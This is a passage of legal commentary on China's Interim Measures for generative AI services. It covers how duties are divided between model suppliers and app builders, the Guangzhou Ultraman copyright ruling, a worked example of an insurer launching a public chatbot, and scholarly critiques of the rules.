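The main gap in the Interim Measures is that they do not divide duties between a company that supplies a model and one that builds a service on it. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it offers its model only through a programming interface, and defines a user as any organisation or person that generates content with a service. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model is therefore both a user of that model and a provider to its own customers. The deep synthesis provisions have a separate category for those who supply the technology, but the Interim Measures did not adopt it.

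In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website whose image generator, built on another company's model, produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. It found that the website had infringed copyright and had failed to take reasonable care, because it had no complaints channel, gave users no warning about infringement and did not label its images. The court awarded 10,000 yuan but refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the website had not trained the model. The decision gives app companies a fairly clear list of precautions but leaves open what the model's developer would have owed.

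### From a staff tool to a public chatbot

If an insurance company trains an open model further on old letters to customers and lets its own staff use it to draft replies, the Interim Measures do not apply under Article 2. The company does not need to register the model, and it does not yet have the labelling and complaints duties in the Measures. But the Personal Information Protection Law already applies to the letters, since they contain customers' names, claims and perhaps medical details.

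A year later the company decides to put the model on its website as a chatbot. Under Article 7, it now has to show that the open model came from a lawful source and that the company had consent or another legal ground for training on the letters. Customers who let the company use their details to settle a claim probably did not agree to this training. If the company paid people to rate draft replies, it needs annotation rules that meet Article 8, and writing them afterwards will not fix poor ratings. The cheapest solution may be to retrain the model on cleaner data.

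The company must then decide whether Article 17 covers a chatbot that answers questions about insurance. A bot that only quotes policy terms has little power to mobilise anyone, so the company could argue that the article doesn't apply. But if the bot can discuss any subject a customer raises, the company would be unwise to rely on that argument, and should complete the security assessment and model registration before launch. Local recording might have been enough if the company had connected its website to a registered model instead of training its own. The algorithm filing is due within ten working days of launch.

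From the first day of public use, the company is responsible for the chatbot's answers as a content producer under Article 9. It must have an agreement with registered users, label generated content, protect conversation records and run a working complaints channel. It must also watch for illegal answers and illegal use, and report both under Article 14.

When all this begins is less certain if the company opens the tool in stages. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* notes that the meaning of "public" is open to interpretation. The term covers anyone visiting the website but not the company's employees, and it is unclear whether it covers independent sales agents or a partner bank's staff. A cautious company would ask the provincial regulator before giving them access.

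### Too strict, too vague or too lenient

*A Red Flag*, a note by two law professors at Chinese universities, first criticizes the Measures for outcome-based liability, which makes a provider liable for what its model produces no matter how careful it was. Article 9 is good evidence for this reading. The same responsibility is harder for a chatbot company to meet than for a publisher, because the company cannot check millions of answers in advance the way a publisher can check an article before printing it.

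Other parts of the system depend more on what the provider does. Article 14 requires a provider to act when it discovers illegal content, and the Guangzhou court looked at the precautions the website had failed to take. Even the 2024 test for registration allows one unacceptable answer in ten. None of this protects a company after launch if its chatbot produces something politically serious, so the note's objection is strong for that kind of content. It is weaker for ordinary factual mistakes, because Article 4 requires only effective measures to improve accuracy.

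Zou and Zhang, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, are more concerned with the conflict between the regulator's aims. The Measures are meant to keep public services safe, especially in their content, and to spread the technology through industry. They argue that this tension has produced different kinds of obligation, which will make the rules hard to implement, and that a future AI law should clarify and balance the responsibilities of everyone involved. The supply-chain problem supports their view. The insurance company can write a good complaints policy, but it may know very little about the data behind the open model it started from, and Article 7 still makes it responsible for ensuring that the model has a lawful source.

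By contrast, Angela Zhang considers Chinese AI regulation lenient compared with that of Europe and the United States, and warns that rules which lag behind the technology could lead to accidents or even disasters. Her concern is compatible with the complaint about strict liability, because the Measures place heavy demands on what a chatbot tells the public but contain little on other dangers. They set no limits based on a model's abilities. A company can develop a very capable model and use it throughout its own business without registering it under the Measures, as long as it does not offer it to the public.
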